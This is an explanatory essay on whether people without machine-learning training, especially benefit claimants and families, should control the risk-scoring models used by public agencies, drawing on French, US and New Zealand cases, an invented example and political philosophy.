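# Lay control over public-sector machine-learning models

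## How a public-sector model reaches a decision, and who chooses what

Public agencies usually have more cases than their staff can examine. A benefits office cannot check every claim by hand, and a child protection hotline cannot send an investigator after every call. Many agencies therefore rank their cases with a statistical model, a formula that turns what the agency already knows about a person into a number. The number is typically an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as an error in a claim, and officials look first at the people who score highest.

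Machine learning derives such a formula from past records. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, distinguishes it from automation in which people write the rules by hand. People choose what a learned model predicts, which records it is built from, what information it uses, and how high a score must be before someone visits a home. The model can still seem to leave nobody responsible for its results, because no official wrote down that having a student child should count against a family. At present, agencies, their contractors and their data scientists make most of these choices. Advocates of lay control want people without machine-learning training, above all the people whom a model scores, to make some of them.

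### Where governments use such models

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues list policing, tax audits, fraud detection, child protection, services for job seekers and early warnings in schools among the applications. It is hard to establish how many systems are running, though the scale of individual systems is easier to see. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 practitioners in five countries in late 2016. While looking for interviewees, they found no coordinating body with a reliable register, and some of the lists that central agencies shared matched poorly with actual practice.

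In France, the local offices of the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), the national family benefits fund, pay 13.8 million households each month, largely based on what claimants declare about their income, work and household. Cnaf began using a new risk score in January 2026, and its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes how the score was built. In 2024, with the previous version, the offices made 31.5 million checks, most of them automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. The score prompted only 166,000 checks, less than 1% of the total. But it prompted 46% of the 91,000 checks that agents made on site, so it matters most for the most intrusive checks. Cnaf expects its inspectors to spend more of their time on score-driven checks as other kinds become obsolete.

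In the United States, the federal government is funding wider use of predictive models in child protection. Under the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply by 13 July 2026 for about ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000, from a total of $6 million. The intended uses include decisions at hotline intake, flags on high-risk cases during investigations, and risk scores that help to allocate resources. The Administration wants the funded sites to serve as a model for the rest of the country and reports, without giving a count, that child welfare agencies are increasingly using such tools. In its press release, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, officials say the scores are meant to help steer low-risk families away from the system and bring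 forward the cases that need immediate attention.

New Zealand has gone further in automating decisions with handwritten rules. The New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* gives the Ministry of Social Development a general power to approve automated systems for "any decision" under the provisions it administers, subject to safeguards. The bill received assent on 4 June 2026 (New Zealand Parliament, 2026). Since 1 July, under the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), a system has reviewed two benefits for people who care for other people's children. It continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer misses the deadline. *Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, describes this as applying set criteria where no discretion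 is required. The system uses no learned risk score, but the question of who wrote the criteria still arises.

### The choices behind a score

The first step in building a learned model is to choose a target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Cnaf's target is an overpayment of at least €600 that has run for at least six months. This choice determines which errors count. Underpayments make up a quarter of the sums that checks correct, but a file with a large underpayment and no overpayment counts as a non-event. Cnaf defends the choice by citing the share of errors still uncorrected after two years, which is 10% for underpayments and 60% for overpayments. This is a fair argument for an agency that wants to correct as many errors as possible. Someone living on the benefit might reply that one missing payment does more damage than several excess ones. Keeping the threshold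 at €600, where it stood in 2018, was also a choice, because benefits have risen with inflation and the same sum now takes in more households.

The target may also differ from what the agency cares about. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gives each family reported to the child abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), published by an advocacy outlet hostile to such tools, points out that the score estimates the chance of placement in foster care within two years. Most abuse goes unrecorded, but the county records every placement because it makes the placements. A model with this target partly predicts the county's own behaviour. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the same difficulty in policing, where arrests stand in for crime.

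The next choice is the training records, the past cases from which the model learns. Cnaf used 12,000 files from two annual audits, which draw claimants at random, and 18% of these files met the definition of the target. Had it used the files that inspectors had picked out as suspicious, the model would have learned the inspectors' habits along with the errors. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn of a loop of this kind in policing: a model sends more officers to a district, the officers make more arrests there, and the arrests become evidence that the district is dangerous. Random audits avoid this, but they require inspecting people whom nobody suspects. The age of the records is also a choice, often made by default. The previous French model, in use until the end of 2025, relied on records from 2015 to 2017, although the rules for two major benefits had changed since then.

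A factor, also called a feature or variable, is a piece of information that the model takes as input, such as age or district. Cnaf tested sensitive factors by asking whether the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. Sex and address failed this test, while children's ages passed because entitlement depends on them. Nationality would also have passed, since the rules set special conditions for foreigners, but Cnaf removed it at the outset as too sensitive. Receipt of a disability benefit passed too, and is absent from the model only because it was dropped in the later statistical selection.

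Cnaf also excluded past checks and data on behaviour, such as how often a claimant logs in or telephones, except for corrections to income declarations. These declarations now arrive pre-filled with data from employers and other agencies, and one of the two formulas that make up the score counts claimants' corrections that no official has verified. Cnaf's reason, given in the minutes of its ethics committee, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), is that households that report income at least €150 lower than the pre-filled figure in two or more declarations are 2.9 times as likely to fall within the target.

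The records could not have determined these choices. A different body with the same 12,000 files could have kept nationality or dropped receipt of the minimum income, which raises a household's score. Who makes such choices varies. Veale and colleagues interviewed a contractor who had built a score of the risk of knife crime around gang members for a city police force, cutting 18,000 candidate factors to eight. The contractor and the police had agreed beforehand on a target accuracy of about 75%. The contractor built the model with and without the sensitive factors, showed the police how much predictive power those factors added, and let the police decide whether to include them.

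Each factor then receives a weight, which fixes how strongly it counts in the score. Cnaf uses logistic regression, a standard method that adds up the weights that apply to a person, together with a constant, and converts the total *z* into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The member of parliament Couturier stated in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question to the French government, that the earlier model's weights ranged from −0.81 to +0.89. A household total of −1.5, for example, converts to a probability of 18%. One more factor with a weight of +0.89 would raise the probability to 35%, and one with a weight of −0.81 would lower it to 9%.

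The software finds the weights that best fit the training records. If the agency later drops a factor, the data scientist normally refits the model, which means having the software estimate the remaining weights again. People choose the method. Cnaf chose a simple one so that people could understand the result, and it keeps the weights fixed for several years so that inspections prompted by the model do not feed back into it. Two tax agencies in the study by Veale and colleagues had the skills for more complex methods but often did not use them, because managers accepted a system more readily when they could follow its logic.

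A score has no effect until the agency sets a threshold, the score above which it acts. Often the agency ranks everybody and takes as many people from the top as its staff can handle. The threshold is then partly a budget decision, made by people who may never have seen the model. When the agency has more freedom, it has to weigh missed errors against needless visits, which is a value judgment that machine learning cannot settle.

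Officials who judge the result also need the right measure of success. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that his forecasts of car accidents looked almost 100% accurate to senior managers because nearly all of his 40 million records contained no crash. Only 20% of the accidents he predicted happened. That figure is the hit rate, the share of inspected or flagged cases in which the predicted problem turns up.

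An official makes the final decision. In France, an inspector examines the whole file and may find that the claimant is owed money. Only 7% of the score-driven checks in 2024 led to a finding of fraud. The US grant terms require agencies to explain how staff can override a score on professional grounds. Officials had discretion before the models were introduced, and how they used it is part of the case for the models. Cnaf suggested to its ethics committee that without a score, inspectors would select files by their own criteria, which may also be biased.

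### Control and its neighbours

Lay control is the power of people without machine-learning training to change a model, to change its use, or to decide whether an agency uses it at all. Some lay people already have this power. The police managers who chose between two versions of the knife-crime score needed to see the options and how much accuracy each would lose, but they did not need to know how the contractor had built either one. The debate is about whether to give comparable power to affected people, meaning those whom a model makes predictions about or whose treatment depends on its output. They might bar the model from using a factor (factor removal), change how much particular factors, goals or kinds of error count (reweighting), or make public statements about the model that the agency must receive and, in stronger forms, answer (public commentary).

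Agencies already offer several safeguards that resemble lay control without amounting to it, most commonly transparency. Cnaf put the source code of its new model online, the first time it had done so for the version in use. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group challenging the score before France's highest administrative court, noted in a filing that the fund was still arguing for secrecy in the same case five days later. Solidaires, a union federation taking part in the case, welcomed the publication but continued the suit, arguing that the score discriminates against the poorest claimants. Anyone can now read the weights, and a claimant who objects to one can go to court or to the press, but cannot change it.

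An explanation tells a person how the agency reached a decision. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a justification, which defends the decision by appeal to some norm. A family may understand that having an adult child in the household raised its score and still think that the child's presence should not count.

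An appeal goes further, because it can change an outcome. Yurrita and colleagues define it as opposition to a decision that the person considers faulty, and distinguish it from recourse, in which people change the facts about themselves that the system uses. Both come after the event and concern one result. A claimant who wins her appeal gets her money back, but the factor that led to the inspection keeps its weight and will count against the next claimant. According to earlier research that Yurrita and colleagues review, people may want to contest a system's goals or the use of automation at all, and an individual appeal does not allow for such objections. Contestability by design is closer to lay control. These researchers use the term for systems that stay open to human intervention from the first plans onwards.

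In New Zealand, people can have an official review an automated benefit decision, but they have little say over the system itself. The Ministry of Social Development promises to tell people when it has used automation in their case, and a member of staff will carry out any review. The law that expanded the automation passed with little outside scrutiny. Crimp, in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*, reported that Parliament debated the bill under urgency, which skips the committee stage where the public can comment. In its disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development (2026) acknowledges that it did not engage with Māori on the specific proposals, although they are over-represented among claimants, and that the Privacy Commissioner remained concerned about the breadth of the new power. In future, the ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and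 the Human Rights Commission on its standard for automated decisions, but it can decide whether to consult anyone else.

Consultation is harder to classify, because it can become a form of control. Cnaf's ethics committee includes anti-poverty and human rights associations alongside academics, board members and staff. At two successive meetings in 2025, its members questioned the choice to look only for overpayments. Cnaf explained its reasons and added figures on underpayments to some of its tables, but kept the target. The associations thus influenced what the agency disclosed, but the agency alone decided what the model predicts. Consultation could be similarly limited under the US grant terms. Agencies must engage families and communities in "design and oversight", but must also explain how the agency will set weights and thresholds. A state could meet both requirements by holding meetings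 where families can speak but not make any decisions.

### An invented city

Real models have too many factors for their workings to be visible at a glance, so a small example will help. All the numbers in it are invented. A city pays a benefit to 1,000 people and has the staff to inspect 500 of them. Its model uses two factors: whether the claimant has a migration background (M) and whether the claimant lives in district N. Each is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. The risk that a claim is wrong is

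risk = 5% + 10 points × M + 4 points × N

The weights here are plain percentage points, which spares the reader the conversion that logistic regression needs. The claimants fall into four groups.

| Group | Claimants | Risk of a wrong claim | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither M nor N | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| N only | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| M only | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Both M and N | 400 | 19% | 76 |
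| All | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |

If the city chose its 500 inspections at random, it would expect to find 60 of the 120 wrong claims, a hit rate of 12%. If it follows the model's ranking, it inspects the 400 people with both characteristics and then the 100 with a migration background only, and finds 76 + 15 = 91 wrong claims, a hit rate of 18.2%. Any threshold above 9% and up to 15% selects the same 500 people.

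The list consists of exactly the 500 claimants with a migration background. Of these, 409 have made a correct claim and are inspected anyway, while the 29 wrong claims among the other 500 claimants go unnoticed. Four in five claimants with a migration background live in district N, compared with one in five of the others. The district is therefore a proxy for migration background, meaning that it carries information about migration background because the two are correlated. Because of this correlation, the effects of removing either factor from the model are not obvious in advance.

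The example assumes, generously, that the city's past records of errors are accurate, so the risks in the table are the true ones. If inspectors had for years checked migrants' files more closely than other people's, the records would show more errors among migrants even if everyone made mistakes at the same rate. Part of the 10 points would then reflect the closer checking.

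## Why people who are not experts might be owed a say

Suppose a claimant in the invented city learns that her migration background adds 10 points to her score, and thinks it should add none. She may be right, but that alone would not entitle her to a say in the decision. The city could answer that its data scientists understand the model, that voters elected the council in charge of the benefits office, and that an official will look at her file if she complains. An argument for giving her more of a say has to show what these arrangements leave out.

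Arguments for giving lay people a say appeal to the value judgments in a model, to what affected people know, or to the power an agency holds over them. These arguments also differ in what would defeat them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental reasons against rule by experts, which depend on its results, from reasons that hold regardless of the results. If participation turns out not to improve models, the instrumental reasons no longer apply.

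### Value choices

1. An agency that builds a model has to settle questions of value that data cannot answer.
2. Technical training gives nobody special authority on such questions.
3. Where nobody has special authority, the people bound by the answer should share in giving it.
4. Affected people should therefore share in the value choices behind a model.

The claim that models contain value judgments is the easiest to defend. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that anyone who uses a predictive model takes a position, at least implicitly, on whether it is fair to treat one person according to how others have behaved. A data scientist who tries to remove discrimination from the model must write a moral constraint into the mathematics. People can also disagree about what evidence is good enough. In Binns's example, being a woman may correlate with responsible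 driving without causing it, and some people think that only a cause justifies different treatment.

The invented city faces such a question with the 100 claimants who have a migration background and live outside district N. Inspecting them finds 15 wrong claims and disturbs 85 people whose claims are correct. Software can estimate both numbers, but somebody has to judge whether finding the 15 wrong claims justifies disturbing the 85 people.

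Other choices are more technical. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a defence of democratic control, accepts that non-experts should not make technical decisions, just as people without medical training should not make diagnoses. It counts the choice of data and goal among the decisions that can depend on values. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for systems in public space: residents would have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would work within those limits. This division is sensible, but someone has to decide which choices are technical. Cnaf's choice of logistic regression looks technical, but it also made the weights easier for claimants to read. If data scientists alone decide which choices are technical, they also decide how much say everyone else has.

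One objection to the premise about technical training is that people accept expert control of medicines and bridges, where mistakes can kill. Nobody votes on the dose of a drug or the thickness of a bridge cable, and a risk score may seem no different.

Experts can be left to work on a bridge because almost everyone agrees that it should stay up. In a benefits office, people disagree about the aim. Some want to correct as many errors as possible, and others want to start with the errors that hurt claimants most. Claimants are also inspected to protect public money, whereas a patient takes a drug's risks for her own health and can usually refuse it. Nor can claimants switch to another provider, a contrast with private services that Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) draw in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

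Even for bridges, expert control has limits. Engineers calculate the load, but residents and councils argue about whether and where to build, and *The urban right to AI* points out that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure. The comparison therefore supports letting data scientists estimate the weights, but gives little reason to let them choose the target. Medicines are a harder case, because a regulator that approves a drug also judges which side effects are acceptable, and most people leave that judgment to the regulator. But that regulator has a public mandate, while the contractor who built the knife-crime score had only an agreement with the police.

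The hardest step is showing that affected people should have a share of control. Even if data scientists have no special authority on fairness, it does not follow that claimants do. Binns presents this as a dilemma. If the agency's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the affected person's standards always prevail, someone with unusual views can reject even an accurate and responsible model.

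Binns's solution is public reason, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls and others developed for laws and political institutions. It requires rules that bind everyone to have a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. An agency that uses a model would have to defend both its evidence and its values on those terms. Public reason also limits what affected people can demand. Binns imagines landlords who have long favoured tenants of one religion, and a tenant score corrected to remove that bias. The tenants who lose their old advantage cannot expect others to accept their complaint.

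Under Binns's definition of accountability, an agency owes affected people a justification for its decision. If they find the justification inadequate, the agency may face a sanction and may have to revise the decision. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, similarly wants officials to justify a model in public. Neither requirement lets affected people choose the model.

Public reason is also better at excluding bad options than at choosing among acceptable ones. Cnaf can defend a target limited to overpayments, and it could have defended one that included underpayments. Reasonable people could accept the grounds for either, so somebody still has to choose between them.

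Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, defends the principle of affected interests, which holds that people have a claim to take part in a decision because it affects their interests. He argues that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, since who is affected depends on what is decided. On most questions, that is nearly everyone. Taxpayers, for example, have an interest in overpayments just as claimants have an interest in inspections. Leaving aside how to decide who counts as affected, the principle supports giving claimants a share in the choice among acceptable options, but not a veto. It does not show that their share must be larger than the one they already have as voters.

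### What the records miss

1. Affected people know things about their situation that the agency's records leave out.
2. Some of this knowledge would change the model, or what the agency does with it.
3. The agency cannot reliably obtain it unless affected people have a say.
4. An agency that wants a good model should therefore give them one.

The premises about useful knowledge are plausible, within limits. In the invented city, living in district N adds 4 points to the risk, and the records don't show why. Residents might know that a large local employer issues payslips late, so people often have to guess their income. The city could then approach the employer and prevent errors that it would otherwise have to look for. But the residents would not know how often people elsewhere make mistakes. People learn about particular cases and causes from experience, but building a model also requires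 rates, which the city has to get from its records.

Officials have such knowledge too. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes public administrations as communities of practice, where officials work out what the public's interests require through discussion and criticism, among themselves and with elected representatives. They rely partly on practical knowledge that nobody has put into words. Frost argues that machine learning is largely incompatible with this way of working, and would remain so even if engineers overcame bias and opacity. If so, a model may discard what caseworkers know as well as what claimants know. This is a reason to limit such models or change administrative law, as Frost suggests, but a weaker reason to give claimants control over them, since the knowledge Frost wants to protect belongs to officials.

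The argument from knowledge is weakest in assuming that an agency must give people a say in order to learn from them. A doctor can learn about symptoms by asking, without letting the patient write the prescription. An agency could likewise interview claimants or try out a model with a small group. The best reply is that whoever asks also chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. When members of Cnaf's ethics committee questioned the exclusive focus on overpayments, the fund supplied more figures and kept the target. But a duty to respond in public would make inconvenient facts harder to ignore while leaving the final choice with the agency. The argument therefore supports public commentary with a duty to answer more clearly than it supports control.

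The argument that lay participation brings benefits also depends on evidence that is hard to collect. *Power to the People?* (2022) regards participation as an important tool when used with care, but acknowledges that its benefits are difficult to measure and to attribute.

Consulting people because their knowledge is useful to the agency also raises a moral difficulty, which Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) discuss in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, drawing on the philosopher Pohlhaus. Members of a marginalised group who sit on a committee may do more to ease a system's introduction than to protect the people they represent. An institution that excluded a group in the past may expect its members to repair the resulting gaps, which Pohlhaus compares to expecting wheelchair users to become architects in order to make buildings more accessible. The institution may also set a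 standard of proof that experience cannot meet, as when people of colour must show that each slight they report was not a misunderstanding.

Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants and recording their views, so that anyone can check what became of those views. They also recommend that participants work mainly on governance (whether and on what terms to use a system) and on design only where governance requires it. They argue that governance takes less labour than design and transfers more control. This is good advice, but it rests more on a concern about power than on a need for information.

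### Power over people who cannot leave

1. A public agency's model affects what people can do, and they cannot opt out.
2. People subject to such power are dominated if they have no influence over it in return, even when those who hold it use it accurately.
3. Domination is unjust, and only a share in control removes it.
4. Affected people should therefore have a share in control over the model.

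Wielinga and Buijsman take their account of domination from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who considers people dominated if others can "determine without reciprocation the conditions of their action". Republican philosophers, who understand freedom as the absence of domination, often use the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill. By the same reasoning, making a model more accurate would not end domination by it. In the invented city, the risks are assumed to be accurate, but the claimants the city inspects still had no part in deciding how to use them.

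Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, denies that AI raises its own demand for legitimation. As Wielinga and Buijsman report his reasoning, AI is always part of an institution that already has the relevant powers. They reply that social media networks could not have such an influence without their algorithms. That reply does not apply to a benefits office, which could inspect claimants long before it had a model.

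A better reply is that the model decides who is subject to an existing power. With 500 random inspections, each of the 1,000 claimants in the invented city has a 50% chance of being inspected. Under the model, the chance is 100% for people with a migration background and zero for everyone else. The inspectors have gained no new powers, but both groups are now in a very different position. It is harder to say how serious the change must be to count as domination, and Wielinga and Buijsman leave the question partly open. A single short inspection might not qualify, but an investigation that could end with a child in foster care surely does.

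In the premise about influence, "influence" has to mean a fair share in collective control, because almost no individual can change a law by voting, and it would be odd to call every citizen of a democracy dominated for that reason. But ordinary elections may already provide that share, and Wielinga and Buijsman largely concede the point. They write that a system would not dominate people insofar as a democratically elected government had ordered it, though it could still be oppressive towards groups whose views received too little weight. Their complaint about domination applies to systems that civil servants develop on their own authority, which Wielinga and Buijsman say has often happened in Dutch municipalities.

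The argument from power is the most direct of the three for control, because neither an explanation nor a polite hearing gives people power in return. How strongly it applies depends on how a model came about. It applies more strongly to the target that Cnaf set for itself than it would to one that the French parliament had debated and set.

### Participation and elected government

Himmelreich opposes direct and broad participation in decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He denies that AI needs separate legitimation, and argues that such participation duplicates the work of existing democratic institutions and uses so many resources that it leads to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

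The charge of duplication is persuasive where a legislature has settled the matter. If parliament had fixed the model's target and listed the permitted factors, a panel of claimants that changed them would be overruling the electorate. But laws are seldom so specific. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that allows generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Such a law would not show that the legislature had decided to let companies replace their translators. New Zealand's Parliament likewise approved a general power to automate benefit decisions and left the ministry to choose where to use it.

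Binns answers a similar objection, that democratic law already applies public reason to algorithms. Legislators cannot foresee every way a system will develop, and a breach of discrimination law may go unnoticed until somebody has to account for the system. This supports accountability in addition to legislation, but not yet control by affected people.

Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so that officials do not make value choices without enough democratic control. In a benefits office, this could mean that the council approves the target or that a minister defends it before parliament. Councillors and ministers rarely have training in machine learning, so this would be lay control in the broad sense. It would not give affected people a special role, which is the main point of disagreement.

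The best argument for a special role is that elections serve some affected people badly. Benefit claimants are a minority of voters, and a risk score is unlikely to decide an election. Some claimants with a migration background may not be citizens and may have no vote at all. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that a group can remain dominated under a democratic law if the process that produced the law took too little account of the group's interests. This argument justifies a separate channel for particular groups and decisions, which is a much narrower conclusion than the call for broad participation that Himmelreich attacks.

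Even a separate channel would not be democratic just because people took part in it. If 30 of 1,000 claimants come to an evening meeting, nobody has elected them, and the other 970 cannot vote them out. Supporters of participation recognise this. *Power to the People?* leaves decisions to democratic institutions and laws where those handle them better, and warns that participation can become a means of co-optation. Gilman argues in *Democratizing AI* that participation brings wider values and more scrutiny into decisions, but that a badly designed process can backfire.

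What people are allowed to discuss matters as much as how many of them attend. According to Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), current initiatives all leave out the question of whether to use AI in a field such as child protection, except for the narrow categories that the European Union's AI Act bans. People who can discuss only the details of a system have little control over it.

Himmelreich's objection to the burden of participation is partly about fairness. The most marginalised people, he writes, "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" that participation demands, so a process meant for them may fill up with others. *The urban right to AI* answers that cities should scale participation to the risk of a system and weigh its burden against the damage from harmful systems and lost trust. *Democratic AI is Possible* adds that not everyone has to be interested all the time.

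Payment would also help, but Wielinga and Buijsman admit that it has limits. Many people who deal with an unemployment benefits agency are unable to work, so they may be unable to participate either. Participation is then of limited use, and the agency must find other ways to represent them. None of these replies includes figures for the cost of a fair process. They make participation reasonable for a few high-stakes models, but do not answer Himmelreich's objection for the many minor ones.

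The charge of moral short-sightedness also has some merit. A panel in the invented city could spend months on the 10 points for migration background without asking why 12% of all claims are wrong. The cause might be a confusing form, and changing the model would not fix that. A panel that could also question the form would avoid this mistake, but its remit would extend well beyond AI.

Himmelreich's last objection is that participation does not necessarily fix the discrimination and stereotyping that lead people to call for democratic AI. A majority may be content with a factor that burdens a minority. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process that effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help, though they present this only as plausible and cite no results. They accept that majority voting alone is insufficient and that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination. Their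 main reason for participation is that people should have a voice in the process even if the outcome stays the same. That reason will satisfy someone who already accepts the argument from power, but it does not rebut Himmelreich's objection.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, but they allow that it may have drawbacks.

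### Lawful procedure and review by an official

A more modest view is that an agency has done enough if it follows the law and lets an official review individual decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation takes this approach to fully automated decisions, providing for human intervention, a chance for people to express their point of view, and a right to contest the decision. Legal scholars defend human intervention as a way to protect dignity and correct machine errors. It can also preserve caseworkers' discretion to fit a general policy to individual circumstances.

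People seem to value human review of algorithmic decisions. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers, then ran an online study in which 223 participants read about a municipality that used an algorithm to detect illegal holiday rentals, either with or without a human decision-maker. Participants judged the human and algorithm together to be more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone, and further analysis suggested that they also credited the combination with more integrity. Those who saw more ability and integrity tended to rate the process as fairer. Earlier comparisons had been inconclusive. The participants were also reacting to a written scenario, and the study measured how fair the process seemed, not whether an official would catch a mistake. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubts that human overseers can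 do what policies expect of them.

Even a perfect reviewer would correct only individual results and leave the model's weights unchanged. Most of the people the invented city inspects would have no wrong decision to contest, because 409 of the 500 have made a correct claim. They might still object to the inspection itself, and to the rule that selected them rather than their neighbours.

Legal procedures can change that rule if a court finds that one of its factors is discriminatory. But the law mostly sets limits within which an agency can make many different value choices. Legality and review are therefore enough for someone whose only concern is a mistake in her own case. They do not answer the argument from value choices, which is about how the agency chooses among lawful options. Nor do they answer the argument from power, unless the people bound by the rules also had a fair share in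 making them.

### What people say they want

The philosophical case for giving lay people a say is stronger if they want one. The most relevant survey comes from Allegheny County, home of the child protection score. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) asked residents in April and May 2021 about algorithms in local government. Of the respondents, 73% were concerned about a lack of transparency, 65% about a lack of public involvement in creating and maintaining the tools, and 65% about third parties such as the police having access to the data.

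Approval depended heavily on the sector. While 71% agreed that governments should use algorithms in transportation, only 37% agreed for social services and 37% for criminal justice. Non-White respondents were two to three times as likely as White respondents to disagree strongly with the use of algorithms across sectors.

The sample may not be representative. The researchers emailed 7,982 people on a university register of volunteers for research, and 1,566 (19.6%) completed the survey. About a fifth of those on the register had no email address, and they tended to be older, African American and less educated. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but weighting cannot correct for any difference in outlook between people who volunteer for research and people who do not. The researchers say that a margin of error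 would be inappropriate.

The questions also have weaknesses. Respondents rated their agreement with ready-made statements of concern, a format that tends to encourage agreement. Only 8% said at first that they knew of any algorithm the city or county used, although about two-thirds recognised at least one from a list. Many were therefore expressing concern about something they had hardly thought about. The sample also represents residents in general, few of whom will have been the subject of a call to the child abuse hotline. Above all, a person who worries about too little public involvement may want to vote on the model, attend a meeting, or simply know that somebody independent is watching, so the survey is good evidence of unease but only weak evidence that residents want control.

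Experiments come closer to separating control from explanation. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the groups try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps people value the power to change a result even when they decide not to use it. Wielinga and Buijsman also allow that the participants may have satisfied themselves that no better division was available. In either case, the participants were dividing goods among themselves and could see everything at stake, whereas a claimant sees only her own file.

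## What people need to understand before they can control a model

How much people need to understand depends on what they want to do. A claimant who hopes to avoid another inspection needs to know what led to the last one. Someone checking a model for mistakes needs its formula and data. A panel that chooses the model's target needs to know what the agency wants to achieve and who would bear the burden, but may not need the formula. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk judges the explanations governments could give by who gains power from each.

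### Advice on how to qualify

A counterfactual explanation tells a person which facts about her would have had to be different to change the decision. An immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit with more savings. Such explanations are easy to follow, and an agency can give them without publishing its model or data. Their defenders also argue that they protect people's autonomy, because someone who knows how to reverse a refusal can still plan her life.

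Pamuk accepts that correct advice lets a person do more, but she objects that it also makes the person dependent. The applicant cannot check the advice. She can only follow or ignore it, and if she badly needs the permit she will have to follow it. Many changes might reverse the same decision, and current methods usually pick out only one or a few, so whoever designs the selection gains some power over how people live. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency advising parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want their child back. She writes that "empowering subjection is still subjection", even though the advice gives the parents a way to reach their goal.

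Caseworkers who don't use a model also set conditions of this kind. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a caseworker, and a caseworker's demands are more likely to make sense to them. People who follow a model's advice also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

In the invented city, counterfactual advice would not help anyone, because everyone the city inspects has a migration background, which they cannot change. A claimant who also lives in district N could move away, but her risk would fall only from 19% to 15%, and the city would still inspect her. She would have escaped inspection only if she had no migration background. She cannot act on this counterfactual, but she can learn from it what she might object to in the rule. Counterfactuals can therefore be more useful to critics of a system than Pamuk's account suggests, provided that the agency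 does not limit them to things people can change.

### Publishing the workings

Transparency, in the technical sense, means disclosing how a model is built and how much each factor contributes to its results. When a model is too complex for anyone to read, experts often build a simpler model that imitates it and use the simpler one to estimate which factors counted most.

Pamuk objects that this transfers power to the experts. An imitation leaves things out, and its builder decides what to omit. The results contain more technical detail than most people can use and too little explanation of what it means, so the public needs someone to interpret them. Officials often need the same help, and may get it from the companies that developed the tools. These intermediaries also have to decide what counts as bias, although they are unelected and rarely accountable under existing rules. Publishing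 information about a model may not resolve disputes about bias either. Allegheny County published a good deal about its child protection score, and researchers still disagree about whether it is biased.

Pamuk considers transparency necessary but insufficient. Her argument applies less to simple models such as Cnaf's, whose published weights anyone can read without an imitation. Some intermediaries, such as the groups challenging the French score in court, do not work for the government or its suppliers.

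Even a formula that everyone can read leaves out much of what matters. The invented city's whole model would fit on a postcard, but readers couldn't tell from its two weights which groups the city inspects, because that also depends on how many people are in each group and how many inspections the city can afford.

### Justifying the system

Pamuk proposes that officials give a system-level justification, a public defence of a model's purpose, goals, trade-offs and effects on different groups. She lists five things officials could justify: the result in one person's case, the rule that produced it, the choice of what the system optimises, how its developers trained it to do so and how well they did it, and its effects on society. Counterfactuals and technical transparency deal with the result and the rule, but Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three.

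She starts from the fact that some statistical patterns make no intuitive sense even to experts. If a parent's shopping habits raise a risk score, an official may be unable to explain why. But the official can explain why the agency predicts this outcome, which mistakes it considers worse, and which families face more investigations. People can judge these choices by values they already hold.

According to Pamuk, a court can check whether a model complies with existing law, but a new model also resembles a new policy. It gives new importance to characteristics that people share, and so creates winners and losers. For her, whether the result is fair is a political question, and officials owe the public an answer. She disagrees with Binns, whose appeal to public reason, in her view, puts the standard for judging a model beyond political dispute and leaves citizens to receive justifications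 passively. She would let officials give partisan reasons and have citizens contest them through legislatures, public hearings, the press or protests.

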